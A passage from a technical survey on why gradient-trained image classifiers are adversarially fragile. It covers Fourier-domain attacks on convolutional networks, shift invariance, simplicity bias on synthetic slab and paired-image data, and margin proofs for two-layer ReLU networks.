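To see the cost in the ordinary sup-norm, compare two weight vectors of ℓ2 length 1. One has a single nonzero weight, so its ℓ1 norm is 1. The other is a sine wave with height √(2/d). The average absolute value of a sine wave is 2/π times its height, so its ℓ1 norm is about 0.9√d. For 3,072 pixels in a row and a score of 1, the radii are:

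| Weights | ℓ2 radius | Sup-norm radius | Fourier sup-norm radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 1 | 1 | 0.018 |
| One sine wave | 1 | 0.020 | 0.71 |

The two classifiers are equally robust to Euclidean perturbations, but at equal score, the sine-wave classifier tolerates a sup-norm change only a fiftieth as large as the other does.

Training can produce a classifier that relies on a wave even when a single pixel would give a larger sup-norm radius. Suppose every positive example is a row of 3,072 pixels containing a sine wave of height 0.1, plus a spike of height 1 at a pixel where the wave is zero. Every negative example is minus this row. A linear classifier that uses only the spike has a sup-norm radius of 1, the best possible. The wave's two Fourier coefficients have magnitude 2.77, while the spike contributes only 0.018 at each frequency, so a two-layer linear convolutional network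 converges to a classifier that relies almost entirely on the wave. Its Fourier radius is 2.77, but its sup-norm radius is 0.079. Gradient descent directly on w gives a Fourier radius of 0.27 and a sup-norm radius of 0.083, so convolution makes the Fourier radius about ten times larger and the sup-norm radius slightly smaller.

Faghri and colleagues tested the Fourier prediction on synthetic data like that used for the other linear classifiers. The convolutional network slowly approached the most robust solution but did not quite reach it, possibly because training was too short. Using an explicit penalty on the ℓ1 norm of the Fourier coefficients gave a solution close to the optimum.

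### Attacking one frequency at a time

Faghri and colleagues also designed an attack for this norm. With a budget of ε for each Fourier coefficient, each round has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input image.
2. Take the Fourier transform of this gradient.
3. Keep the phase at each frequency, but set every magnitude to ε.
4. Transform the result back into pixels and add it to the image.

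After several rounds the total change could exceed the budget, so the attack shrinks any coefficient larger than ε back to ε. For a linear classifier, one round finds the worst perturbation. The method resembles the usual sup-norm attack, which keeps only the sign of the gradient at each pixel. The budget can vary by frequency, which allows attacks that use only low or only high frequencies.

On CIFAR-10, perturbations from the Fourier attack were concentrated around details of the object, while ordinary sup-norm perturbations looked like random noise. High-frequency attacks on a network with standard training succeeded with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Low-frequency attacks failed at that size, and Faghri and colleagues used 50/255 for them.

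Faghri and colleagues then attacked about 25 models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences. Most had been adversarially trained against sup-norm or ℓ2 perturbations, and six had been trained to withstand corruptions such as noise. For each model, they recorded the largest budget that lowered accuracy by no more than one percentage point. The models trained on corruptions without adversarial training did about as well as the adversarially trained ones. At a budget of 20/255, every model's accuracy was close to zero.

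The size of the perturbations makes this collapse less surprising. A perturbation whose Fourier coefficients all have magnitude ε has the same Euclidean length as one that shifts every pixel by ε, so a budget of 20/255 allows a typical pixel change 2.5 times the 8/255 of the standard sup-norm benchmark. The experiment shows that the defences do not carry over to this attack, but it does not compare convolutional networks with others, so it cannot confirm that gradient descent gives deep convolutional networks the bias proved for linear ones. The proof does not extend directly to them either, because the dual-norm formula for the radius requires the score to change linearly with the input.

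### Narrow filters and high-frequency perturbations

The theorem for linear networks predicts that only a few frequencies are used, but not which ones. Attacks on real image networks tend to use high frequencies, and Caro, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Translational symmetry in convolutions with localized kernels causes an implicit bias*, attribute this partly to narrow filters. Their argument uses the Fourier uncertainty principle, by which a pattern confined to a few pixels cannot also be confined to a few frequencies. The single bright pixel above is the extreme case. They prove that in linear convolutional networks, narrower filters move more of the effective weights' energy to high frequencies.

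They also ran experiments, first using full-width filters and networks with one or three hidden layers, both linear and non-linear. For non-linear networks, they used the gradient of the output with respect to the image in place of the effective weights. The Fourier ℓ1 norm of the weights changed with depth in convolutional networks, while the ℓ2 norm in fully connected networks did not, and the adversarial perturbations followed the same pattern. This suggests that something like the linear result holds in non-linear networks.

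They then compared full-width filters, narrow filters, and "locally connected" layers, which look at small patches but use different weights at each position. For each network they measured the frequency below which half the energy of the adversarial perturbations lies. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), this frequency was higher for narrow filters than for full-width ones. It was also higher than for locally connected layers with the same patch size, so sharing weights across positions matters as well as narrowness. The pattern did not hold for two simpler datasets, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). Caro and colleagues attribute this to a lack of useful high-frequency features in those datasets. When they varied the filter width from 3 to 32 pixels on greyscale CIFAR-10, the share of perturbation energy at high frequencies fell as the filters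 widened, and the effect was stronger in deeper networks.

In another test they hid a class-specific noise pattern in one frequency band of every CIFAR-10 training and test image. A network that learned to read the pattern could classify the images perfectly. The test accuracies of the linear networks were:

| Network | No hidden pattern | Low-frequency pattern | High-frequency pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
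| Full-width filters, 1 hidden layer | 39.8% | 100% | 41.4% |
| Full-width filters, 3 hidden layers | 40.1% | 100% | 41.0% |
| Narrow filters, 1 hidden layer | 41.8% | 100% | 53.6% |
| Narrow filters, 3 hidden layers | 42.5% | 100% | 98.5% |
| Locally connected, 1 hidden layer | 40.7% | 100% | 46.2% |
| Locally connected, 3 hidden layers | 42.2% | 100% | 54.7% |

A full-width filter can match any narrow one if its remaining weights are zero. The full-width networks could therefore have represented the solution that reached 98.5%, but training did not find it.

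Caro and colleagues also attacked pretrained networks on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Perturbations against purely convolutional networks had the highest frequencies, followed by those against hybrids and then those against vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches. These networks differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one that varied only filter width.

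We also cannot infer from a perturbation's frequency how large it must be to succeed. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, tested whether changing a network's preferred frequencies makes it more robust. They began with convolutional networks trained to match activity in the human visual cortex, which are more robust than ordinary ones. Across these networks and controls, robustness correlated at −0.81 with the share of perturbation energy in the highest frequency band and at 0.98 with the share in a middle band. They then trained new networks on a mixture of ordinary images and images with the phases scrambled outside a chosen band. Shifting networks towards low frequencies improved their robustness only modestly, although it changed their frequency use much more than matching brain activity had. Shifting them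 towards the middle band made them less robust. So reducing a network's reliance on high frequencies may do little for its robustness, even if filter width explains the frequency of the attacks.

### Do attacks target the frequencies a network uses?

Basile, Karantzas and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency maps reveal the correlation between Adversarial Attacks and Implicit Bias*, mapped the frequencies a trained classifier needs to label an individual image correctly. They built on the method of *Understanding Robustness and Generalization of Artificial Neural Networks Through Fourier Masks*, which learns a filter for the frequencies of an input. They froze the classifier, multiplied each Fourier coefficient of the image by an adjustable number between 0 and 1, and trained these numbers to preserve the correct label, with an ℓ1 penalty that pushed unnecessary ones towards zero. A second map,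 trained on the attacked image to preserve the wrong label, shows the frequencies the attack needs.

For a ResNet-20, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, the two maps had an average cosine similarity of 0.48 to 0.49 under three attacks. The standard deviation was about 0.27, so the similarity varied greatly between images. A linear correlation measure gave 0.25 to 0.30. A non-linear measure, which compares how many variables are needed to describe the two sets of maps together and separately, gave 0.60 to 0.66. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the non-linear measure gave 0.62 to 0.63 for a convolutional ResNet-18 and 0.56 to 0.59 for a vision transformer.

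Some correlation is expected, since an attacked image is almost identical to the original and both maps come from the same classifier. The transformer gave similar results, which suggests that the link is not specific to convolution. Basile and colleagues use the maps to represent implicit bias, but they do not vary the training method, so their results show which frequencies a trained network uses but not why.

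They also trained one map per class to preserve correct labels and reverse attacks. When trained on projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly follows the gradient while limiting the size of the perturbation, the maps raised accuracy under that attack from 0% to 54% but lowered accuracy on clean images from 92% to 74%. An attacker who knew the maps could design perturbations to defeat them.

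### When shifting the image must not change the answer

Gunasekar and colleagues' network ends in a fully connected layer, so it can respond differently to an object in different places. Many convolutional networks instead average the last convolutional layer over all positions. With circular convolutions that move one pixel at a time, this makes the output identical for every circular shift of the image. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) shows that this property can itself make a network fragile.

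Suppose a linear classifier must label every shifted copy of an image correctly. The average of all the copies is a uniform image, so the average score depends only on brightness, the Fourier coefficient at k = 0. The lowest score cannot exceed the average, so the classifier can separate the classes only by brightness. For example, one class could be a white dot on grey (one pixel at 1, the rest at 0) and the other a black dot (one pixel at −1). An unrestricted linear classifier then has an ℓ2 radius of 1. Darkening every pixel by 1/d cancels the white dot's extra brightness, so a shift-invariant classifier has a radius of 1/√d, or 0.036 for a 28 by 28 pixel image.

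Singla and colleagues prove that the same result holds on these two images for infinitely wide two-layer networks without bias terms. The fully connected network has a radius of 1, while the shift-invariant convolutional network has a radius of only 1/√d. Trained networks of ordinary width gave similar results.

Here the choice of model can cause the fragility before training begins. In a two-layer shift-invariant network without bias terms, many faint black dots can outweigh one white dot because their effects add up. Shift invariance alone does not rule out robustness, though, because adding bias terms can prevent this. For example, a network that averages ReLU(x − ¼) − ReLU(−x − ¼) over all pixels is unaffected by changes smaller than ¼ to grey pixels, and its ℓ2 radius on both images is about 0.71 at any image size.

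The best-controlled test on real data used MNIST. Singla and colleagues trained networks with one convolutional layer of 1,000 filters, each 28 pixels wide, and varied only the amount of circular padding around the image. A random shift left the prediction unchanged 18% of the time with no padding, when the network was equivalent to a fully connected one, and 98% of the time with the most padding. The more shift-invariant networks were less accurate under ℓ2 and sup-norm attacks.

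Comparisons between established architectures support the same conclusion. When CIFAR-10 images were shifted, AlexNet, an early convolutional network, kept its prediction 35% of the time, compared with more than 75% for ResNets. AlexNet was less accurate on clean images, but its accuracy fell more slowly as attacks grew stronger. Such comparisons are harder to interpret because the architectures also differ in depth and many other ways.

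Other work tries to improve robustness by building symmetries into the network. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (2025) starts from the idea that adversarial perturbations often violate known symmetries, and builds networks whose features transform with the image when it is rotated or rescaled. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026), however, finds that exact invariance to circular shifts helps mainly when the attacker shifts the image circularly, and much less when the attacker crops it or shifts it by a fraction of a pixel.

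Under ordinary ℓ2 attacks, the data can determine whether a convolutional network is more or less robust than a fully connected one. Singla and colleagues made two synthetic datasets, each with 50 vectors per class and 2,000 coordinates per vector. When the vectors were random and perpendicular to each other, the average distance to an adversarial example was 0.113 for a fully connected network and 0.033 for a shift-invariant convolutional one. When one class contained waves with odd frequencies and the other contained waves with even frequencies, the average distance was 0.129 for the fully connected network and 0.272 for the convolutional one. Shifting a wave does not change its frequency, so requiring the same label for every shift does not bring these two classes closer together.

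## Networks that use only the simplest feature: slab data and paired images

A linear convolutional network tends to use only a few frequencies, even when others would help it classify the image. Shah and colleagues looked for similar behaviour in ordinary non-linear networks, using data in which they knew every useful feature and its complexity. The networks relied on only the simplest feature, so their decision boundaries were much closer to the data than necessary.

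### Slabs, paired images and the shuffling test

Each synthetic input has 50 coordinates, any one of which is enough to identify its class. In the first coordinate, positive examples lie between 0.1 and 1 and negative ones between −1 and −0.1, so a single threshold at zero separates them. Each of the other 49 coordinates is a "5-slab", in which the classes alternate over five separate intervals, with negative examples in the middle and at both ends and positive examples in the two intervals between. A classifier needs four thresholds to distinguish the classes in a 5-slab. A second dataset combines one 5-slab with 49 7-slabs, so even the simplest feature is non-linear. Shah and colleagues rotated the data at random before training, so the features did not line up with the network's inputs.

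A second dataset consists of images that join a handwritten digit from MNIST to a picture from CIFAR-10. One class pairs a zero with a car, and the other pairs a one with a truck. The digits are much easier to tell apart than the vehicles, but GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, still reached 95.4% accuracy when it could use only the cars and trucks.

To find out which feature a trained network uses, Shah and colleagues replaced that feature in each test example with the same feature from another example chosen at random. The label and the rest of the input stayed the same. If accuracy falls to 50%, the network depends entirely on the shuffled feature, and if nothing changes, the network ignores it. They also measured how well the network's scores ranked positive examples above negative ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is random:

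| Data | Networks | Simplest feature shuffled | All other features shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear coordinate and 5-slabs | fully connected, convolutional, recurrent | 0.49–0.51 | 1.00 |
| One 5-slab and 7-slabs | fully connected, convolutional, recurrent | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Digit and CIFAR picture (three choices of classes) | four large convolutional networks | 0.50–0.54 | 1.00 |

The networks could learn the complex features. When Shah and colleagues removed the simplest feature, the same networks reached 100% accuracy on the slabs with the same number of examples. Changing the activation function, the optimizer, the scale of the initial weights, dropout or weight decay made no difference. Only the starting point mattered, as a network that had first learned to use 7-slabs still relied on them somewhat after further training on data with a linear coordinate, although it also began to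 use that coordinate.

The networks relied on the simplest feature even when this reduced their accuracy on ordinary test data. In another dataset, the first coordinate is uninformative for a tenth of the examples, so a classifier that uses only this coordinate can reach at most 95% accuracy. The other coordinates are 7-slabs, each of which allows 100% accuracy. Shah and colleagues tried 180 training settings for each network and kept the best, but test accuracy was only 94% to 95%, and it fell to 50% when they shuffled the first coordinate.

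*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) repeats the paired-image experiment. Accuracy was 48.05% with the digits shuffled and 99.85% with the CIFAR pictures shuffled. Adding a penalty that favours simple functions barely changed either figure.

However, shuffling only tests the final prediction, and a network may contain information that its last layer does not use. *Divide and Conquer Self-Supervised Learning for High-Content Imaging* (2025) recommends training a new final classifier on data with shuffled digits to check whether the earlier layers learned anything about the CIFAR pictures. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) uses a method called spectral dynamics, which treats the top ranks as the most important features, and finds networks that use the CIFAR half. So the bias found by Shah and colleagues may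 not apply to every way of learning from these images.

### How much margin the ignored features are worth

In the first slab dataset, the two classes are at least 0.2 apart in every coordinate, so a threshold halfway between them is at least 0.1 from any example. The smallest ℓ2 radius for a classifier that uses only the linear coordinate is therefore 0.1.

A classifier can use all 50 coordinates by adding up one zigzag function per coordinate. Each function's absolute value is the distance from the coordinate to the nearest threshold, and its sign matches the class on that side of the threshold. Each coordinate then adds at least 0.1 to the correct class's score, for a total of at least 5. No zigzag changes faster than its input, so a perturbation of Euclidean length ε can change the total by at most ε√50. The smallest radius is therefore at least 5/√50, or about 0.71, which is seven times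 the 0.1 obtained from a single coordinate. No classifier can do better, because some examples with opposite labels are only 1.41 apart, which is twice this radius.

With d coordinates of this kind, the advantage grows like √d. An attacker has to disturb many coordinates to defeat the combined classifier, but only one to defeat the classifier the networks learned. Shah and colleagues confirmed this by looking for a single perturbation that causes errors on most inputs. More than 99% of the size of these perturbations was in the simplest feature, and the perturbations were almost the same for networks with different architectures. This would explain why an attack designed for one network often works on another.

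The advantage depends on the norm. If an attacker can change every coordinate of the unrotated data by 0.1, combining the features gives no benefit, because the attacker can also change each additional coordinate the classifier uses. Both classifiers have a sup-norm radius of 0.1.

### Why the complex features stay unlearned

Shah and colleagues proved a version of this result for networks with one hidden layer of k ReLU neurons. The data have one linear coordinate, x₁ = y, and one 3-slab coordinate, x₂, which is 0 for negative examples and +1 or −1 with equal probability for positive ones. The remaining coordinates are random noise. The output weights vⱼ are fixed at ±1/√k, and the hidden weights start at small random values and are trained. Training minimizes the hinge loss, which is 1 minus the correct-class score, or zero if the score exceeds 1.

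While all the scores are below 1, each step adds to a neuron's weights the average of η vⱼ y x over all examples, where η is the step size and examples that don't activate the neuron count as zero. For the linear coordinate, y x₁ is always 1, so every active example changes the weight in the same direction. About half the examples are active, so the weight grows by about ηvⱼ/2 per step. For the slab coordinate, only positive examples contribute, and those with x₂ = +1 nearly cancel those with x₂ = −1, so the weight stays close to its small starting value.

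After t steps, the scores are about tη/4. They approach 1 after about 4/η steps, when the loss and its gradient are close to zero. The weight on the linear coordinate is then at least about √d times the weight on the slab, and the test error is close to zero. The network does not use the slab because it learns the linear coordinate first, which leaves almost no gradient for learning the slab.

The theorem shows that the network ignores the slab, but with only one slab this reduces robustness only slightly. Leaving aside the noise, the linear classifier has an ℓ2 radius of 1, and the best possible radius is about 1.12. Shah and colleagues note that the result also holds when the linear coordinate has a much smaller margin than the slab, and the loss is then greater. The constants in the proof require more than 10³⁰⁰ dimensions, so the evidence for networks of realistic size comes from the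 experiments.

### Ensembles and adversarial training as remedies

An ensemble averages the predictions of several networks, which helps if the networks use different features. Shah and colleagues first tested ensembles on data made entirely of 5-slabs, with so few training examples that a single network reached only about 75% accuracy. Networks with different starting weights learned different slabs, and an ensemble of ten improved accuracy by about 20%. They then used 7-slabs with a linear coordinate that was uninformative for half the examples. Every network learned the linear coordinate and made the same mistakes, so the ensemble's accuracy stayed at 75%.

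Shah and colleagues tested adversarial training on data with ten 5-slabs and ten 7-slabs, giving the 7-slabs wider gaps between the classes. A classifier that used all 20 features could withstand ℓ2 perturbations of about 0.62, while one that used only the 5-slabs could withstand about 0.30. Networks with 1,000 neurons per layer learned to resist perturbations of up to 0.25, using only the 5-slabs. With training perturbations of 0.3 or more, accuracy fell to 50%, and doubling the width did not help. Adversarial training therefore made networks combine several simple features, but not the complex ones. Shah and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy to problems with optimization, so we cannot tell from this experiment which features a network would have used if it had trained successfully at 0.3.

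On the paired images, adversarial training with a sup-norm budget of 0.3 raised accuracy under attack from about 0% to between 98% and 99%. Shah and colleagues report that the networks still ignored the CIFAR pictures. (Their table lists accuracies of about 50% with the CIFAR half shuffled, but this is the result one would expect from shuffling the digits.)

### Simplicity as dependence on a few directions

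The slab and paired-image experiments require a list of features drawn up in advance, which we do not have for ordinary photographs. The low-dimensional definition from Morwani and colleagues avoids this. Formally, let P be a projection that keeps the part of an input lying in a k-dimensional subspace, with k much smaller than the number of input dimensions, and let P⊥ keep the rest. A network f shows simplicity bias if some P satisfies two conditions:

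1. f(Px + P⊥x′) ≈ f(x) for inputs x and x′ drawn from the data, so replacing the rest of the input hardly changes the output.
2. A separate network trained only on P⊥x is accurate.

Morwani and colleagues prove that very wide networks with one hidden layer show this bias on a broad class of data. In this data, the coordinates are independent given the label, one separates the classes linearly, and the others do so only non-linearly, if at all. The proof for the feature-learning regime, where the hidden weights change substantially during training, assumes that gradient flow converges. Under that assumption, the network ends up with only two kinds of hidden neuron, however many other useful coordinates there are. Both kinds depend only on the linear coordinate, with weights of opposite sign.

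Here the network uses only the simplest feature because of the margin-maximizing limit of training, not because training stops early. In the hardest examples for the proof, each non-linear coordinate is equally likely to be +1 or −1 in the positive class and is always 0 in the negative class. Putting weight on such a coordinate helps with some positive examples and hurts with others, and the net gain is too small to make up for the larger parameters.

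The theorem assumes that the linear coordinate is at least 1 from its threshold in every example. In the other coordinates, the classes come within 1 of each other, so no threshold can be more than 0.5 from both classes. The simple feature is therefore the most robust single feature, and only a combination of many others can improve on it. With 100 other coordinates spaced this way, the best ℓ2 radius would be about 5.1, compared with 1 for the network.

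In the lazy regime, the hidden weights barely move, and the network behaves like a linear classifier on fixed features. Morwani and colleagues prove the result in this regime for a more specific dataset. Its first coordinate is γ for positive examples and −γ for negative ones, and the other coordinates follow the ±1 and 0 pattern above. For large d, and γ between 7 and a small multiple of √d, the network's predictions depend only on the first coordinate. Changing that coordinate by about 2γ flips any prediction, although a classifier with a radius of order √d exists.

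For their experiments, they took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, kept its weights fixed, and trained a network with one hidden layer on the 2,048 features it produced. The results in the feature-learning regime were:

| Dataset | Dimensions in P | Accuracy | Other directions replaced | Directions in P replaced | Second network, without P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette, two classes | 1 | 93.1% | 89.9% | 49.5% | 91.4% |
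| Imagenette, ten classes | 10 | 79.5% | 75.9% | 9.3% | 71.9% |
| Waterbirds (water birds and land birds) | 3 | 91.9% | 91.5% | 62.5% | 89.9% |
| Digit and CIFAR picture | 1 | 99.7% | 94.2% | 55.2% | 99.0% |

A few directions determined most predictions, although the rest contained almost as much information about the class. Replacing the other directions still changed the networks' scores by 25% to 39%. Results were similar in the lazy regime, where P had between 1 and 15 dimensions.

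As a possible remedy, Morwani and colleagues trained the second network on the directions the first one ignores, then averaged the two networks' scores. On two-class Imagenette, two independently trained networks shared about 96% of their mistakes, while a pair trained this way shared about 79%. The new ensembles were also more accurate when Morwani and colleagues added random noise to the ResNet features. They did not test adversarial perturbations, and resistance to random noise does not guarantee resistance to an attacker.

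### When a network becomes a linear classifier

*Gradient Descent on Two-layer Nets* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) identifies one case where simplicity is compatible with a large margin and another where it isn't. The paper studies two-layer networks without bias terms. Their leaky ReLU activations multiply negative inputs by a constant between 0 and 1 instead of replacing them with zero.

The favourable case is separable data in which every example x has a mirror image −x with the opposite label. Starting from small enough random weights, gradient flow on a leaky ReLU network converges with high probability to the ℓ2 max-margin linear classifier. Part of the proof uses symmetry. Adding to each neuron a copy with negated input and output weights, then rescaling, does not reduce the margin on mirrored data. Each pair of neurons computes a linear function, because φ(z) − φ(−z) is proportional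 to z for a leaky ReLU φ. So some network that computes a linear function achieves the best margin, and Lyu and colleagues show that only such networks do.

A small change to the data can make this result fail. For any linearly separable dataset, Lyu and colleagues can add three points that make the network converge to a linear classifier with a suboptimal margin. They measure the margin relative to the size of the parameters, but a two-dimensional example shows that the boundary can also end up close to the training points. The original dataset has a positive example at (1, 0) and a negative one at (−1, 0). The three added points are positive examples at (H, 0), (ε, K) and (ε, −K), with H and K large and ε small. The point at (H, 0) makes the neurons line up with the first axis early in training. The other two added points then push equally up and down, so the neurons stay there. The final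 boundary is the vertical line through the origin, which passes within ε of two training points.

The function x₁ + |x₂| classifies all five points correctly, and its bent boundary is at least 0.71 from each of them, which makes it far more robust. A leaky ReLU network with four neurons can represent this function exactly, but gradient flow doesn't find it, so the fragility here comes from training. Adding mirror images would make the linear classifier optimal again, but only by placing examples with opposite labels 2ε apart, so that no classifier could be robust.

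### Are simple features fragile?

One objection to the slab experiments is that Shah and colleagues designed the data to produce the result. They acknowledge that they only conjecture that the result extends to other datasets. Morwani and colleagues provide some support for this conjecture using Imagenette photographs, which nobody designed to contain a simple feature and a complex one. But their networks classified features from a pretrained ResNet, so the experiment shows a bias in the final layers, not in how networks learn features from pixels.

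A simple feature is not necessarily fragile. In the first slab dataset, the linear coordinate has the same gap between the classes as every other coordinate, and the network is fragile only because it does not use the others. The paired images show this more clearly. The networks relied on the digit with or without adversarial training, but their accuracy under attack was about 98% with it and 0% without it. Most of the standard networks' fragility therefore came from how they used the digit, not from relying on it instead of the picture. At an attack budget of 0.3, almost ten times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, the digit was probably the better feature to rely on.

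Dropping a feature makes a network more robust if an attacker can easily reverse that feature, and less robust if the feature would have forced the attacker to make a larger change. The slab results are an example of the second case. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026), by contrast, starts from the view that simpler functions are inherently more robust. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) cites work by Elimadi, who found that adversarially trained models represent fewer features than standard ones, and that the missing features are mostly non-robust. This finding fits the first case, so it does not contradict the slab results.

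### Robust classifiers may have to be complex

A preference for simple functions could also cause fragility because, for some tasks, every robust classifier is complex (Nakkiran, 2019, *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*). In the paper's first example, each of n coordinates equals the label y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. The sign of their sum is a very accurate linear classifier when n is large. With 40,000 coordinates, the sum averages 800 in the direction of the correct class, with a standard deviation of about 200, so the error rate is about 0.003%.

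An attacker who shifts every coordinate by 0.02 can remove all 800. Random noise mostly cancels in the sum, so even noise of up to 0.5 per coordinate leaves the classifier accurate. Nakkiran proves that no linear classifier is robust to sup-norm attacks here, but a non-linear one can round each coordinate to +1 or −1 before adding, which undoes any change smaller than 1.

The fragile classifier in this example uses all 40,000 features, so using more features does not by itself make a classifier robust. Robustness depends on how the classifier combines them, and the same problem arises when a hidden neuron averages several class features.

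In the second example, a robust classifier needs far more computation than a standard one. The input contains a string of bits z and one extra coordinate equal to ε g(z), where g(z) is the label. A standard classifier can read the label from the extra coordinate, but a perturbation of size ε can erase that coordinate's value. A robust classifier has to compute g from z, which takes time exponential in the length of z. Nakkiran calls the extra coordinate an "easy but fragile" feature.

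If real tasks resemble these examples, networks may fail to be robust because the class of models is too limited, not because of gradient descent. This does not explain the slab results, because those networks were large enough to learn the complex features and did so when the simple one was missing. Nakkiran's argument is also compatible with simplicity bias, since he raises the possibility that stochastic gradient descent finds networks that are too simple to be robust, even when robust networks exist.

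### Larger vision models and transformers

*Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) reviews evidence that transformers learn interactions among a few inputs before interactions among many. *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* reports that the outputs of the language models GPT-2, Gemma and RoBERTa depend on a small subset of their inputs. Both findings are consistent with a simplicity bias, but neither shows that this bias makes transformers vulnerable to attack.

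Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, tested the link to robustness directly by making large vision models simpler or more complex. They used CLIP models, which OpenAI had trained to match images with text, and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. In two ResNets they replaced the ReLU with a smoother function, and in a vision transformer they changed the scale of the normalization layers. They measured simplicity as the model's sensitivity to low frequencies divided by its sensitivity to high ones. The table gives accuracy on clean images and under projected gradient descent with a sup-norm budget of 0.03:

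| Model | Version | Low/high sensitivity | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | original | 1.59 | 96.0% | 41.2% |
| ResNet-50 | simpler | 2.39 | 96.7% | 26.6% |
| ResNet-101 | original | 0.57 | 96.9% | 33.9% |
| ResNet-101 | simpler | 0.85 | 97.0% | 22.7% |
| Vision transformer | more complex | 2.64 | 97.7% | 32.5% |
| Vision transformer | simpler | 3.31 | 98.0% | 17.3% |

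Within each architecture, the simpler version was less robust to this attack but often did better on other tests. On CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected test set, the simpler ResNet-50 scored 92.3% and the original 90.2%. A bias towards simple functions can therefore improve generalization to new images while reducing adversarial robustness.

The comparison does not hold between architectures, since ResNet-101 had the lowest ratio of the three original models but was less robust than ResNet-50. The ResNet results may also have arisen because a smoother activation function can give an attacker more useful gradients, making attacks easier to find without moving the decision boundary any closer. Chang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between simplicity and robustness under Pixle, an attack that rearranges pixels and uses only the model's scores. The gradient attacks also varied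 greatly in strength. A second iterative attack with the same budget left the original ResNet-50 at 88.3% accuracy, so a stronger attack might reduce accuracy well below the values in the table.

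## Two-layer ReLU networks on well-separated clusters: proofs that training ends in a fragile network

The networks in the slab experiments were fragile because they used only one feature, but a network can also be fragile because it responds to too many features at once. Vardi and colleagues proved that this happens to two-layer ReLU networks when the training points are nearly perpendicular. Once such a network has fitted the data, gradient flow takes it towards a solution where one small perturbation can cause misclassification at every training point, even when a far more robust network with the same architecture exists. Frei and colleagues extended the proof to new examples from well-separated clusters, and showed that the fragile networks classify these examples accurately when they are unperturbed.

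### One neuron per training point

The networks have the form N(x) = Σ vⱼ σ(wⱼ·x + bⱼ), where σ is the ReLU and training adjusts all the weights and biases. A hidden neuron is active at x if its input, wⱼ·x + bⱼ, is positive. Otherwise it contributes nothing to the output. The m training points xᵢ all have length √d, the same length as a vector whose d coordinates are each +1 or −1.

If the points are exactly perpendicular, a robust network is easy to build. Each point xⱼ gets its own neuron, with wⱼ = 2xⱼ/d, bⱼ = −1 and the label yⱼ as its output weight. This neuron's input is 2 − 1 = 1 at xⱼ and 0 − 1 = −1 at every other training point, so only one neuron is active at each point, and it gives the right label. Since wⱼ has length 2/√d, a perturbation shorter than √d/2 changes each neuron's input by less than 1. The active neuron therefore stays active, the others stay off, and the predicted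 label does not change. No classifier can do much better, because points with opposite labels are √(2d) apart, and half that distance is about 0.71√d.

The points do not have to be exactly perpendicular. If |xᵢ·xⱼ| is at most a·d for every pair, with a below 1, Vardi and colleagues adjust the weights and biases and prove that the robust radius is larger than (1 − a)√d/4. Random points on the sphere meet this condition with a = 1/2 when d is large, even if their number grows like a power of d. The network needs at least as many hidden neurons as training points.

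### An example with 100 perpendicular points

In an example with d = 10,000, the training set has 100 perpendicular points of length 100, half of them labeled positive. Points with opposite labels are about 141 apart, and the network with one neuron per point withstands any perturbation shorter than 50.

By comparison, a linear classifier with weights w = Σ yᵢxᵢ/d, which adds up the positive points and subtracts the negative ones, has a correct-class score of 1 at every training point. The sum has length √100 × 100 = 1,000, so w has length 0.1 and the robust radius is only 1/0.1 = 10. An attacker can reach the boundary from a positive point by subtracting 1% of each positive point and adding 1% of each negative one. Each of these 100 changes has length 1 and lowers the score by 0.01, so together they lower it by 1. Their combined length is only 10 because they are perpendicular.

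This is the ℓ2 max-margin classifier for these points, so no linear classifier has a larger minimum radius. A two-layer network can make the minimum radius five times larger, but the margin problem that describes the limit of gradient flow favours small parameters, and the robust network has very large ones. The table compares three networks that all score exactly 1 on every training point. Multiplying a neuron's input weights and bias by a positive number and dividing its output weight by the same number leaves the function unchanged, so the table gives the smallest ½‖θ‖² possible under such rescaling.

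| Network | ½‖θ‖² | ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|---|
| One neuron per point, with bias | 100 | 50 |
| One neuron per point, without bias | 1 | 14 |
| Sum of all the points (two neurons) | 0.2 | 10 |

Vardi and colleagues compare the first two networks. The second has wⱼ = xⱼ/d and no biases, so its parameters are much smaller. But each neuron's input is zero at all other training points, and a small perturbation can activate every neuron of the opposite class at once. With as many training points as dimensions, a perturbation of length 2.8 changes the output from 1 to −1 whatever the dimension, while the first network withstands any perturbation shorter than √d/2.

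### Every KKT point is fragile

The table does not establish where training ends, because gradient flow is only certain to approach a KKT point of the margin problem, which may not have the smallest parameters. The theorem therefore covers every KKT point. Let p be the largest |xᵢ·xⱼ| over pairs of different training points, and let c be the share of the training set that has the rarer label. (Vardi and colleagues also use the letter c for the bound called a above, which has nothing to do with the labels.) Suppose that

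m ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1)).

Then for every KKT point there is a vector

z = η Σ yᵢxᵢ, with η > 0 and length of order √(d/(c²m)),

such that subtracting z from any positive training point gives an output of −1 or less, and adding z to any negative one gives an output of 1 or more.

If both labels are common, z has length of order √(d/m), while the robust network withstands perturbations of order √d. The ratio between these grows like √m, so fragility increases with the number of points. When the number of points is proportional to d, the points are almost perpendicular, and p is bounded, the length of z does not grow with d. For about √d random points, ignoring logarithmic factors, the length grows like the fourth root of d.

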